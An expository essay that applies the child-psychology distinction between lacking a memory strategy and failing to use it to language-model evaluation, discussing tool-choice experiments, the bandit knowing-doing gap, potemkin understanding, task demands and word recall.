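# Telling apart not knowing a good policy from failing to carry it out in language models

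## What it means to know a policy and fail to carry it out

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. Companies now build these models into assistants and agents that search databases, run programs and make long series of decisions for users. Developers and outside evaluators judge these systems mostly by the share of tasks they complete successfully. A poor result does not show whether the model lacked a good way to do the task or had one and did not act on it.

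Suppose a legal research assistant can fetch any law by its identification number. Its instructions include a table of numbers for the twenty most requested laws, and it has a search tool for finding the rest. A user asks for the first article of the Civil Act, whose number is in the table, but the assistant runs out of time before delivering it. The assistant may have had no workable rule for the case, either because it could not match the request to a row of the table or because it never considered looking there first. It may have been able to use the table but spent its time searching anyway. Or it may have sent the number from the right row and got nothing back because the table was out of date. All three failures score zero, but they need different remedies. Teaching the rule helps an assistant that lacks it, and a reminder may be enough for one that ignores it, but neither corrects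 an outdated table.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible situation. A strategy is a policy put into words or code, such as "look in the table first, and search only if the law is missing from it." Strategy availability means that the model has the strategy, whether from its training, from its own reasoning or because someone supplied it. Strategy use means that the model's actions follow the strategy available to it. An assistant that looks in the table but copies the number wrongly has failed in strategy use, because its actions departed from the strategy when it copied the number. The assistant with the outdated table followed the strategy exactly but still got a bad result.

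Psychologists ran into the same ambiguity long before there were language models, in children who had trouble remembering lists.

### Three deficiencies in children's memory

Young children remember less than older ones, and before the 1960s researchers who offered any explanation usually said that young children had less capacity for memories. Brown and DeLoache (1977), in *Skills, Plans, and Self-Regulation*, dismissed that idea as a restatement of the data. The psychologist John Flavell had already proposed the hypothesis that replaced it, which was that older children and adults remember more because they repeat the items to themselves or sort them into groups while they study.

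Flavell used two terms from earlier theories of learning. A child with a production deficiency does not use a suitable technique unprompted, but can use it after being taught, and then remembers more. A child with a mediation deficiency, which Hayne Reese had described in 1962, uses the technique, with or without being taught, but does not remember more. Brown and DeLoache reduced the theory to three propositions: young children do badly because they do not introduce the technique; teaching it to them improves their performance, at least for a while; and age should matter little on tasks that call for no technique. The third proposition is a check on the other two, because if younger children lagged just as far behind on those tasks, a lack of technique could hardly be the reason.

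Brown and DeLoache also sharply criticized the standard experiment. Researchers sorted children by whether they produced the expected strategy, but learned nothing about what the children who didn't produce it were doing instead. Researchers had also rarely found mediation deficiencies, probably because they kept testing the same few strategies.

Patricia Miller proposed the third term, utilization deficiency, in 1990. *Training and Extension of a Memory Strategy* (Bjorklund, Schneider and colleagues, 1994) describes it as a passing stage between having no strategy and using one well. Children in this stage use a good strategy without prompting, but they gain nothing from it, gain less than older children do, or even do worse than before.

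### Use first, then benefit

Telling these cases apart takes four steps. The experimenter watches whether the child uses the strategy unprompted, teaches it, measures whether the child now uses it, and then measures whether performance has improved. The third step is easy to skip, but without it the results are hard to interpret. If the lesson has no effect on the score, the child may have ignored the strategy or used it without benefit.

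In a 1994 study, Bjorklund and colleagues gave 143 children aged nine and ten a set of 18 picture cards, six from each of three categories such as tools, birds and musical instruments. Each child had two minutes to do anything with the cards that might help in remembering them. The experimenter then covered the cards, set a short puzzle as a distraction, and asked the child to recall as many items as possible. After this first round, the experimenter taught about half of the children that sorting things into groups makes them easier to remember, demonstrated it, and corrected them as they practised on nine other cards. The children received a second list immediately afterwards, then a third later in the same session and a fourth about a week later, both without any reminder.

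The results of sorting were visible on the table, so the researchers could score sorting separately from recall. Their scale runs from 0 for a chance arrangement to 1 for perfect grouping.

| | Before the lesson | Just after it | Same session, new list | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, trained children | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Sorting, untrained children | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
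| Items recalled of 18, trained | 9.58 | 12.11 | 10.67 | 9.64 |
| Items recalled of 18, untrained | 9.03 | 10.23 | 9.52 | 9.23 |

The trained children kept sorting after the lesson, but the benefit to their recall shrank within the session. After a week they were sorting as well as ever and recalling no more than they had at the start. Poor execution is an unlikely explanation, because between 71% and 94% of the children in each trained group sorted perfectly on the two later lists. Bjorklund and colleagues also classified each child individually. They counted a child as having a utilization deficiency if sorting had clearly risen since the first list but recall had gained fewer than two items. By that rule, 37% of the trained children had a utilization deficiency on the third list and 49% on the fourth. A different threshold would change both percentages but not the group averages.

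The usual explanation for why a good strategy stops helping is effort. In the version researchers still use, given by Frick (2022), a strategy may take up so much of a child's attention when first applied that too little remains for remembering. The 1994 results fit this account. Children who practised on typical members of a category (apple, peach, banana) recalled almost four more items just after the lesson than at the start, while those who practised on atypical ones (lime, coconut, prune) gained about one, although part of that difference must be due to the easier list. Bjorklund and colleagues speculated that the children kept sorting because they did not notice that it had stopped helping, or because the strategy was new and they liked it, but had no data to test either idea.

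With use and benefit measured separately, each combination supports a different diagnosis.

| Before the lesson | Use after the lesson | Performance after the lesson | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy used, good performance | | | No deficiency |
| Strategy used, little or no benefit | | | Utilization deficiency |
| Strategy not used | Rises | Rises | Production deficiency, or a missing strategy that the lesson supplied |
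| Strategy not used | Rises | Little or no change | Utilization deficiency |
| Strategy not used | No change | No change | Unsuccessful lesson; the strategy remains untested |
| Strategy not used | No change | Rises | Another cause, such as practice or easier material |

The case in the last row occurs in practice. In the 1994 study, the untrained children recalled about one more item on the second list than on the first, but their sorting did not reliably change. Half of them had the easy, typical items on the second list.

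The third row covers two diagnoses that the experiment as described cannot separate. A lesson that explains the strategy from the beginning will help both a child who knew it but never thought of using it and a child who had never met it. The project description for *Factors Influencing Utilization Deficiencies in Children's Memory Performance*, funded by the German Research Foundation (DFG), defines production deficiency more narrowly, as the failure to produce a strategy that the child already has available and that improves performance when someone prompts it. To show this kind of deficiency, an experimenter needs a prompt that does not give the strategy away, or some separate sign that the child already had it.

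### How common the third deficiency is, and whether it deserves a name

*Instructing Children to Use Memory Strategies* (Bjorklund et al., 1997) reviewed nearly thirty years of training research, covering 39 studies with 76 separate conditions. It sorted the results by the patterns in the table's third, fourth and fifth rows, which are gains in both strategy use and memory, gains in use alone, and gains in neither. More than half of the conditions showed at least one type of utilization deficiency. The deficiency was more common among younger children and, more surprisingly, in training that combined several procedures, such as an instruction and a reason for it, than in training by instruction alone. For strategies that children adopted unprompted, a 1994 review by Miller and Seier, cited in the paper, found evidence of the deficiency in over 90% of the memory studies it examined. Both counts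 record whether the pattern appeared in a study or condition, not how many children showed it, and the 1997 count combines three types of deficiency.

A category that fits nine in ten studies may be too broad. In *Memory Strategy Development*, Waters (2000) asked whether the field needed another deficiency. She objected first that the definition blurred the older distinction between production and mediation. Miller's category does overlap with Brown and DeLoache's mediation deficiency, in which a child produces a strategy but it doesn't help. That description already covers most of what Miller had named. Waters also objected that the new definition left out other ways of using a strategy badly, some of them already documented, and that it assumed children develop in a straight line from no benefit to full benefit, when in fact they vary a good deal.

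Miller (2000), in *How Best to Utilize a Deficiency*, replied by stressing how spontaneous the strategy is. A child who invents a strategy and gains nothing from it differs from one who carries it out on an adult's instruction, but the older term covered both. Clerc and Miller (2013), in *Utilization deficiencies and transfer of strategies in preschoolers*, found some support for this distinction in four-year-olds who, without any teaching, carried a strategy over to a new task but did not benefit from it there. The researchers changed the order of the tasks to rule out the possibility that the new one was simply harder, and a further experiment ruled out boredom and fatigue. Clerc, Miller and Cosnefroy (2014), in *Young children's transfer of strategies*, therefore treat the transfer of a strategy and the transfer of its effectiveness as separate.

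Waters has a good case about the names. Her objection to a fixed sequence of stages has also held up, and Schneider (2015), in *The development of encoding and retrieval strategies*, concludes that children's progress may be more complex and variable than researchers had assumed. Neither point changes the finding that children can use a strategy correctly without benefiting from it, which calls for a different response from forgetting to use it. Miller (1994), in *What Causes a Memory Strategy Utilization Deficiency*, gives an example of such a response. The task was to remember where six of twelve objects were. Some children had already worked out that they should look only at those six, so telling them to do so would have been pointless. When Miller and her colleagues had them name the objects as well, their recall improved, because selective looking had needed a second strategy alongside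 it.

### From children to language models

The definitions apply to language models if we omit the stage of development and keep the part that is measured. A model with a production deficiency has a strategy available that would help, but does not use it unless prompted. A model with a utilization deficiency uses the strategy but gets little or no benefit. The direct counterpart to Bjorklund's lesson is the supplied-strategy test, in which the experimenter writes the strategy into the model's instructions and measures how much performance changes.

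Evidence of availability is harder to get for a model, because we can't directly observe what information it has available. One source is the rationale, the reasoning that a model writes before or alongside an action. Another is the factual probe, a separate question about a fact that bears on the decision, such as whether the Civil Act is in the assistant's table. A set of factual probes is sufficient if the correct answers determine at least one right action, so here the set would also have to ask for the law's number. Researchers can also train a small classifier, called an activation probe, to read the fact from the model's internal activity. To judge the model's actions, they often compute a reference policy and score the model against it. This comparison is fair only if the reference policy uses no information that the model lacks.

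The legal assistant from the beginning has a real counterpart. In *LLM within MCP Matters*, Cho, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a working server for Korean law. The server uses the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of offering data and tools to language models. Its instructions list the 20 laws in greatest demand with their numbers, so a model can get any of these laws with one call to the fetching tool. A model that searches first usually still gets the law, but wastes a call. Cho and colleagues counted a trial as a hit only if the model's first call fetched the law with the correct number. Each model answered five questions 50 times under each of nine conditions, for a total of 54,000 trials.

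In the original server setup, which included a search tool, nine of the 24 models scored below 15%. When the search tool was removed, 23 of the 24 scored 98% or more, including eight of those nine. A further condition without the table showed that the models had been reading the numbers from it rather than recalling them from training. Nearly all of the models could therefore use the table, but many did not when they also had a search tool. Cho and colleagues call this a behavioral preference. Because removing a tool also leaves a model with fewer ways to go wrong, they treat the condition without search as a control for ability rather than a pure measure of preference.

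Cho and colleagues then tested whether prompting would get the model to use the ability it had left unused. They wrote three additions to the server's texts. A directive above the table told the model to use the listed numbers and not to search for those laws. A worked example contrasted a correct call with an incorrect one. A hint in the search tool's description pointed the model back to the table. They ran all eight combinations of the three, including none, so they could measure both main effects and interactions. The main effect of the directive is the average result over the four conditions that include it minus the average over the four that do not. The additions interact if the effect of one depends on which others are present.

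Averaged over all models, the directive and the example were equally good, each worth about 20 percentage points. The averages conceal almost everything of interest, as five of the models show (hits in percent):

| Addition to the server's texts | GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4.1-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Directive | 83 | 98 | 0 | 27 | 20 |
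| Example | 90 | 9 | 100 | 60 | 82 |
| Hint | 6 | 26 | 28 | 7 | 3 |
| Directive and example | 100 | 99 | 100 | 91 | 100 |
| Directive and hint | 86 | 99 | 0 | 89 | 38 |
| Example and hint | 93 | 36 | 99 | 85 | 84 |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| None, search tool removed | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 54 |

GPT-5 is close to a textbook production deficiency, since it didn't use the table unprompted but did once given either the directive or the example. GPT-5.2 behaved more oddly. The directive, an explicit order to do the right thing, lowered its score from 5% to 0%, while the directive and the example together raised it to 100%. The example alone also gave 100%, so testing one addition at a time would have revealed this recovery, although Cho and colleagues say it would not. The full design is needed to show that the directive could also lower the score when combined with other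 additions. It wiped out the modest gain from the hint, and the score with all three additions was 77%, compared with 99% for the hint and the example without the directive.

Gemini 3 Pro is the better example of two weak prompts that work well together. The directive alone raised its score by 25 points and the hint alone by 5. If these gains simply added up, the model would score 32% with both prompts, but it scored 89%.

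An evaluator who had tried only the directive on GPT-5.2, or only the example on GPT-5-nano, would have concluded that the model could not use the table. In models as in children, an unsuccessful lesson does not settle whether a policy is available. The control for ability can mislead too. GPT-4.1-nano scored only 54% with the search tool removed, which Cho and colleagues read as a genuine lack of capability. Yet it scored 100% with the search tool available when given both the directive and the example, so a few lines of text could supply whatever it lacked.

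The preference does not seem to fade in newer models. GPT-4.1 scored 99% on the unaltered server and GPT-5 scored 1%; Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% and Gemini 3 Pro 2%. Cho and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards successful tool calls, which would teach a model to call a matching tool whenever there is one, but the companies do not publish the information needed to check this. They also allow that a model may reasonably prefer information it can verify. The evidence comes from one server, five questions and one wording of each addition, and the newest models date from February 2026. The design also cannot reveal a utilization deficiency, in which a model uses a strategy without benefiting from it, because a correct first call always retrieves the law.

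AI researchers use a looser term, the "knowing-doing gap", for much of this. It means that a model has the correct knowledge, whether the model states it or researchers measure it, but then acts wrongly. The term covers three different failures. A model may be able to recite the rule about the table but search anyway, which is a production deficiency if a prompt would correct it. It may try to follow the rule but copy the wrong number. Or it may know the relevant fact but have no rule for turning it into an action. A reminder would fix only the first failure, a check on copying only the second, and a lesson only the third. The term became established before anyone had distinguished these failures, through an experiment in which models worked out which slot machine was best and then often played another.

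## Choosing between slot machines: right calculation, wrong choice

A multi-armed bandit is a gambling game that researchers use to study decisions under uncertainty. The player faces several slot machines, called arms after the old nickname "one-armed bandit". Each arm pays a random reward around an average that the player does not know. The player pulls one arm per turn, sees what it pays, and tries to collect as much as possible in a fixed number of turns. A player who pulls the arm with the best record gets a good reward now but learns nothing about the other arms, one of which may be better. Researchers usually measure poor play by regret, the reward a player has given up by not pulling the best arm every time.

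The game is useful for distinguishing knowing a policy from following it because it has a good policy that fits on one line. A researcher can check whether a model has worked out what the policy requires and, separately, whether the model then does it.

### The upper-confidence-bound rule

The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule gives every arm a value and picks the arm with the highest. The value is the arm's average reward so far plus a bonus, which is larger the less often the player has tried the arm. In the standard form, given in *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026), the choice at step *t* is

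$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left[ \hat{R}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log t}{n_t(a)}} \right]$$

where $\hat{R}_t(a)$ is the average reward of arm *a* and $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the player has pulled it. The regret of a player who follows the rule grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and in the long run no rule can do better than logarithmic growth. For an untried arm the fraction has a zero underneath, so the bonus counts as infinite. The rule therefore tries every arm once before it compares any averages.

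Suppose a player has made ten pulls on four arms.

| Arm | Times tried | Average reward | Bonus | UCB value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 1.48 |
| B | 3 | 0.5 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| D | 0 | none | infinite | infinite |

The rule calls for D. Most people would call a player greedy for choosing A, which has paid best so far. But *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025), which reports the main experiment on this question, defines the greedy choice as the tried arm with the highest UCB value. By that definition, C is greedy, and A and B count as "other". Once the player has tried every arm, the tried arm with the highest UCB value has the highest value of all, so choosing it counts as optimal. A choice can therefore be greedy in this sense only while some arm is still untried.

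In the conference version of the paper, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) give the bonus as $\alpha\sqrt{\log t / n}$, with an adjustable constant α where the standard form has √2. The sample answers they wrote for a training experiment use a simpler bonus, $\sqrt{1/n}$. D comes first and C second in the table above with α at 1 or √2, and also with the simpler bonus.

Once every arm has been pulled, the choice between them can depend on the exploration constant. In an example from *When Greedy Wins* (2025), a paper about training models on bandits, the player has made 21 pulls. One arm averages 1.723 over ten pulls and another averages 0.995 over two. With a constant of 1, the first arm scores higher, at 2.27 to 2.23. With √2, the second scores higher, at 2.74 to 2.50. A model that uses a different constant from the examiner's can therefore choose a different arm without making a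 mistake.

### What Gemma 2 calculated and what it chose

Schmied and colleagues tested Gemma 2 27B, which Google released in 2024. The model played 64 games of 50 steps each, or 3,200 decisions, choosing among coloured buttons that stood for slot machines. The researchers prompted it to follow the UCB algorithm by writing the algorithm down, computing a value for every button, approximately if necessary, and choosing accordingly. The prompt did not contain the formula, so the model had to recall it.

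To score "knowing", the researchers recomputed the true values from the history of the game. They counted a rationale as correct if the model gave its highest value to the right button. The model's numbers did not have to be exact, because it struggled with logarithms and square roots. To score "doing", they classified each button the model pressed as optimal, greedy or other.

Schmied and colleagues reported that 87% of the rationales were correct, but that even with a correct rationale the model chose the greedy button 58% of the time and the optimal one 21%. Elsewhere the same paper gives 64% greedy and 89% correct. The full table in the conference version resolves one of these discrepancies. The last row here is calculated from their first.

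| Percent | Greedy | Optimal | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All decisions: rationale correct | 58.1 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 90.3 |
| All decisions: rationale incorrect | 7.2 | 0.6 | 2.0 | 9.8 |
| Only decisions with a correct rationale | 64 | 24 | 12 | 100 |

The six original cells add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so the 58% and 21% are shares of all decisions. When its rationale was correct, the model chose the greedy action 64% of the time and the optimal action 24% of the time. The other discrepancy remains, because the correct rationales add up to 90%, which matches neither 87% nor 89%. Whichever figure is right, the model usually calculated correctly, but it acted on those correct calculations about a quarter of the time.

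A player that has tried nine of ten buttons and never tries the tenth cannot make another optimal choice in that game, however well it chooses among the nine. Every later step counts as "greedy" or "other". The 58% may therefore mostly reflect one persistent habit of ignoring untried buttons, rather than about 1,900 separate mistakes.

The habit also appears when nobody mentions UCB. In ordinary games with ten buttons, where models were told only to earn as much as possible, the 9-billion and 27-billion versions of Gemma 2 tried about 65% of the buttons when they wrote out their reasoning, and the 2-billion version tried 40%. Without written reasoning, all three tried only about 25%. They stopped trying new buttons after about ten steps, and doubling the length of the game did not change this for the two sizes tested. Models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families behaved similarly. But when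 numbers replaced the colours in the game's wording, the largest Gemma tried almost 90% of the ten buttons.

### Where the answer goes wrong

Schmied and colleagues also print one of the model's answers in full. The model had pressed blue four times and green seven times, and had not pressed the other buttons. It wrote down a correct UCB formula and gave values of about 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green. It gave the untried buttons a value of infinity and wrote that it would explore them later. It then stated that green had the highest value, and pressed green. Its closing explanation described the untried buttons as high priority, but called green's value "high enough to warrant another try".

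The model pressed the button that its rationale had named, although the researchers present this as a case of knowing without doing. The mistake came earlier, when the model went from the list of values to a conclusion. The scoring cannot detect this, because it checks the values and the final action but not the sentence that connects them. An evaluator who took the label "knowing without doing" literally would try to repair the link between reasoning and action, which was sound in this answer.

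The model also said that the formula favours green because more presses make its average more reliable, but the formula's bonus favours buttons with fewer presses. So the model could recall the formula and get the values roughly right while misunderstanding its purpose. "Knowing" therefore overstates what the test measured, even if a correct statement can sometimes show knowledge. We can't tell from one printed answer how common this pattern was among the 64% of cases.

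### Four attempts to change the behaviour

If this were a production deficiency, a better prompt should help. The original prompt already told the model to follow the rule. In preliminary experiments, Schmied and colleagues also told it in strong language to prioritize untried buttons, adding that a button with an infinite value is always better than the rest. They report that the findings remained similar but give no numbers. This is evidence against a simple lapse of attention, although one prompt can fail where another succeeds completely, as GPT-5.2 did with the Korean law server.

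In a more drastic "try-all" condition, the model had to press every button once before it could choose freely. Schmied and colleagues found that this helped more than any other method they compared, and that the 27-billion-parameter model then performed almost as well as the UCB rule. They concluded that models choose well once they have enough information but are weak at gathering it. In 2026 they left out the remark about the 27-billion-parameter model but kept the conclusion.

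The result shows that the trouble lies in the early presses, but it is weaker evidence that the model can carry out the UCB rule. The researchers measured regret here, not how often the model's choices agreed with the UCB values. In so short a game, a player who pressed the button with the best average after the first round might also have come close to UCB's regret. Forcing the first presses also removes every situation in which the researchers could have scored a choice as greedy.

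The researchers then tried reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own rationales, pressed buttons, and became more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. After 30,000 updates, the share of the ten buttons that the 2-billion-parameter model tried had risen by 12 percentage points. An extra reward for pressing an untried button had a larger effect, raising the share from about 50% to 70%. Regret generally fell too, although in one comparison the 9-billion-parameter model did better without the training. The researchers suggest that exploring may lose more reward than it gains within 50 steps.

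Schmied and colleagues say that this training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but their evidence is indirect. They measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model, because the smaller versions struggled to compute the UCB values, but they report the effects of reinforcement learning on the smaller versions. They give no second table of correct and incorrect rationales to show that a trained model acts on its calculations more often. The trained models could equally have explored more and reduced their regret because they learned to press untried buttons, without acting on their calculations any more often.

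Imitation worked best. The researchers generated 32,000 games played by the UCB rule and trained models to copy them. One set of games included the calculations in words, and the other contained only the choices. Models trained on either set matched the rule's regret, so a Gemma model can learn to behave like the UCB rule without writing out the calculation. But the examples supplied the policy, so this result, like that of the memory lessons for children, doesn't show whether the learner already knew it.

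### Whether the model was trying to follow the rule

All of this assumes that the model was trying to follow the UCB rule. The standard instructions for the button game tell the player to maximize its total reward over the 50 steps, and the UCB instructions seem to have been added to these. The two aims can conflict. In games with twenty buttons, the two larger Gemma models finished with less regret than the UCB rule itself, presumably because the rule uses twenty of its fifty steps to try each button once. Schmied and colleagues call this an artifact of the short game, which is fair as a comment on UCB. But since the model was playing that short game, it may be acting sensibly when it computes the UCB values because the prompt asks for them and then presses a button that has been giving high rewards.

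*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) offers a way to separate these possibilities. It distinguishes having a capability from using it towards a goal, and infers the capability from how well the model does on parts of the task. For the bandit test, one missing part is the final comparison. An evaluator could give the model a finished list of values, including the infinite ones, and ask only which is highest. If the model often answered wrongly, it would lack a step of the procedure. If it answered correctly but kept pressing green during the game, a competing aim would be the more likely explanation. Rewarding the model for following the UCB rule, instead of for its winnings, would test that explanation directly.

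Without such checks, the experiment shows that Gemma 2 27B regularly produced the right values and then didn't choose the button they indicated, but it doesn't show why. The printed answer is consistent with a failure to compare the values, and its remark about exploring later is consistent with a preference for immediate reward.

### The same test on other models

In *PaperGuide*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) reused the test to see whether their training method had narrowed the gap. PaperGuide is an agent that answers questions about scientific papers and is trained to draft a plan before it searches. They compared the 7-billion-parameter version with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model they built it from. Each model played 64 games of 50 steps with three arms, and this time the prompt supplied the formula.

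| | PaperGuide-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning, share of all decisions | 16.5% | 13.7% |
| Correct reasoning and correct action, share of all decisions | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| Correct action when the reasoning was correct | 50.3% | 41.6% |

Wang and colleagues take the last row as direct evidence of a smaller knowing-doing gap. That row is based on about 530 of PaperGuide's 3,200 decisions and about 440 of Qwen's 3,200, and the two sets may not have been equally difficult. The top row matters more because it shows that both models usually got the reasoning wrong. Their main problem was the calculation, so a method that made them follow their calculations more faithfully would often have led them to the wrong arm.

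The prompt may also partly explain the low scores. Both models did worse than random guessing, which would pick the right one of the three arms about a third of the time. The prompt included the formula but no value for its constant *c* and no rule for arms that had not been pulled. The models may have chosen constants that led to a different arm, or written values in a form that the scoring could not read. An evaluator reusing the test should specify a value for *c*, state the rule for untried arms, and check that the model can do the arithmetic before interpreting its choices.

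No one seems to have published a run of this test on a current frontier model, for which the arithmetic should be easy. The closest recent evidence comes from *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which compares language models with statistical policies, including UCB. Models that reason before acting mentioned exploration in 92% of their rationales, yet the options they chose were less uncertain than those chosen by any of the prediction-based policies. How strongly a model said it meant to explore did not correlate with how novel or rare its choices were, and correlated only weakly with how much they widened the range of options tried.

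The paper calls this "an intention-ability gap, not an intention-action gap", meaning that the models act on their intention to explore but do it badly, which would mean they lack a good strategy. The missing correlation alone cannot establish this, since it would also appear if the talk of exploring had no influence on the choices. The argument also needs a separate finding, that the models reliably act on their stated intentions. Even with that finding, a missing strategy cannot be the whole explanation, because much of the failure persisted in agents that had UCB available as a tool.

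## Correct definitions, failed applications, and words recognised but not recalled

Researchers judged whether Gemma 2 knew which slot machine to choose by reading what it had written. This common method assumes that a model knows what it can state correctly. Evaluators often also assume that a model does not know what it fails to state. Researchers have tested the first assumption on models that defined concepts correctly but misapplied them, and the second on models that could not name a word but could pick it out of a list.

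### Why a few exam questions are enough for people

An exam tests only a small part of what a student might need to know. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this is usually enough for people, because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will define a haiku wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write, so one question can reveal the misunderstanding.

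The formal version starts with the set $\mathcal{X}$ of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function $f$ that marks each string as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. $\mathcal{F}_h$ is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ for which

$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \ \text{ and } \ f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \quad \Rightarrow \quad f = f^*$$

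A person who answers every keystone question correctly must therefore have the right interpretation. The same holds for language models if they can have only the interpretations that people can. If models can be wrong in other ways, a model may answer every keystone question correctly and still have $f \neq f^*$. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

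### Good definitions, poor examples

Mancoridis and colleagues used a correct definition as the initial test of understanding. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to judge whether examples fitted the concept, write new examples that met given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or did not fit.

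When a model had defined the concept correctly, its average failure rate was 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing. Guessing gets half of yes-or-no questions right, so the researchers doubled the classification error rate to make 1 mean chance performance. The models therefore got about 28% of the classifications wrong. A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, halves all three figures, but the generating and editing figures are ordinary error rates.

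The averages hide a reversal between two of the subject areas. These are the shares of wrong answers for four of the models, with the doubling undone:

| Percent wrong | Game theory, classifying | Game theory, generating | Biases, classifying | Biases, generating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21 | 22 | 31 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 63 | 41 | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 18 | 100 | 33 | 18 |
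| GPT-4o | 25 | 78 | 31 | 18 |

Three of the four models usually recognized examples from game theory but usually failed to construct them. With biases, all four were better at writing examples than at classifying them. A model that lacked the concepts should do badly at both tasks. The scores for generating examples rest on about ten answers per model, but the pattern suggests that much of the difficulty came from the other requirements of each task. For Pareto optimality, the model had to invent a two-player game with nine possible outcomes, a specified number of which had to be ones where neither player could gain without the other losing. For biases, it had to decide whether the writer of a Reddit post showed a bias such as naive cynicism, and match the majority vote of three psychologists. The psychologists could see the definition, but the question that the researchers quote for the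 models gives only the concept's name.

Mancoridis and colleagues considered whether people who understood the concepts would also fail these tasks, but they tested no people and relied on selected examples of mistakes that such people would not make. The LessWrong post criticizes the lack of human testing and points out that students also memorize definitions they cannot apply. Both objections weaken the claim that the failures are peculiar to models. Still, a correct definition was poor evidence that these models could apply the concept, and also requiring some correct classifications improved the prediction only modestly.

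### Never grasped, or grasped but not applied

In the researchers' best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. But when it then completed a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly said they do not.

Mancoridis and colleagues take such cases as evidence that the understanding is an illusion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares them to the knowing-doing gap. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, also object that the model could explain the scheme and detect the error, so its understanding was not entirely an illusion. They argue that a language model runs many mechanisms in parallel, and that the one needed for the poem may have been missing,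 inactive, misapplied or outweighed by others. The model's answers alone cannot show which. In a case they cite, models failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. When researchers amplified the reliable ones, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100%, so the models already had the ability.

A second experiment by Mancoridis and colleagues helps separate the explanations. They had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a fresh query, whether its own text was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so the model was not applying one stable idea of the concept. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only 2% of cases, though it had misclassified 24% of the researchers' examples. That looks more like consistent misunderstanding or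 disagreement with the people who labelled the examples.

A supplied-strategy test would separate the explanations further. The evaluator would put the model's own correct definition into the prompt for the poem or the game. Because the model could already produce that definition, an improvement would point to a production deficiency. If nothing improved, the evaluator could remove the extra constraints one at a time. If the model then succeeded, that would show that the constraints had caused the failure.

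### The demands of the test itself

Developmental psychologists call requirements like these task demands, meaning difficulties in a test that are unrelated to the ability it is meant to measure. A child may understand a story but fail a test on it because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember.

Hu and Frank (2024) applied the idea to language models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They tested 13 models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters, using a more demanding and a less demanding method for each task. For number patterns and trick problems, they compared free production of the answer with forced choice, which checks which of several given answers the model assigns the highest probability. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or compared the probabilities it assigned to them.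 They made a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage.

The less demanding method generally gave better results, and the difference tended to be larger in smaller models. This interaction with size was statistically significant for every task except the trick problems. One model was tested at ten points during its training, and its abilities also appeared earlier under the less demanding method. These were base models, which had not been trained to follow instructions, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current assistants.

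The explanation for the gap between forced choice and production still applies. Suppose a model reads the definition of "unilateralism" and gives "isolationism" a probability of 90%, "unilateralism" 2%, and every other word less. In free production it will nearly always answer "isolationism". If the researcher offers four options that include "unilateralism" but not "isolationism", the model will choose correctly, because "unilateralism" is more probable than the other three.

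Models can also do better at production than at forced choice. Hu and Frank mention a study by West and colleagues that found this, and suggest the reason may be that the wrong options were deliberately hard to reject. A forced-choice score therefore depends on the wrong options as well as on the model's knowledge.

### Words that models recognize but do not produce

Memory researchers call information available if it is in memory at all, and accessible if the person can retrieve it when needed. Endel Tulving and Zena Pearlstone made this distinction in 1966. A word on the tip of the tongue is available but not accessible, so the person can't produce it, but its first letter may be enough to bring it back.

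Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, looked for the same pattern in six models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They gave each model 1,503 English and 903 Chinese definitions and asked for the word each one described. They reworded the definitions so that a model could not just match a dictionary entry it had seen in training. For each word, they collected the model's most probable answer and 20 random samples, and counted a failure if none of the 21 was acceptable. The models failed on 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese ones, which were harder.

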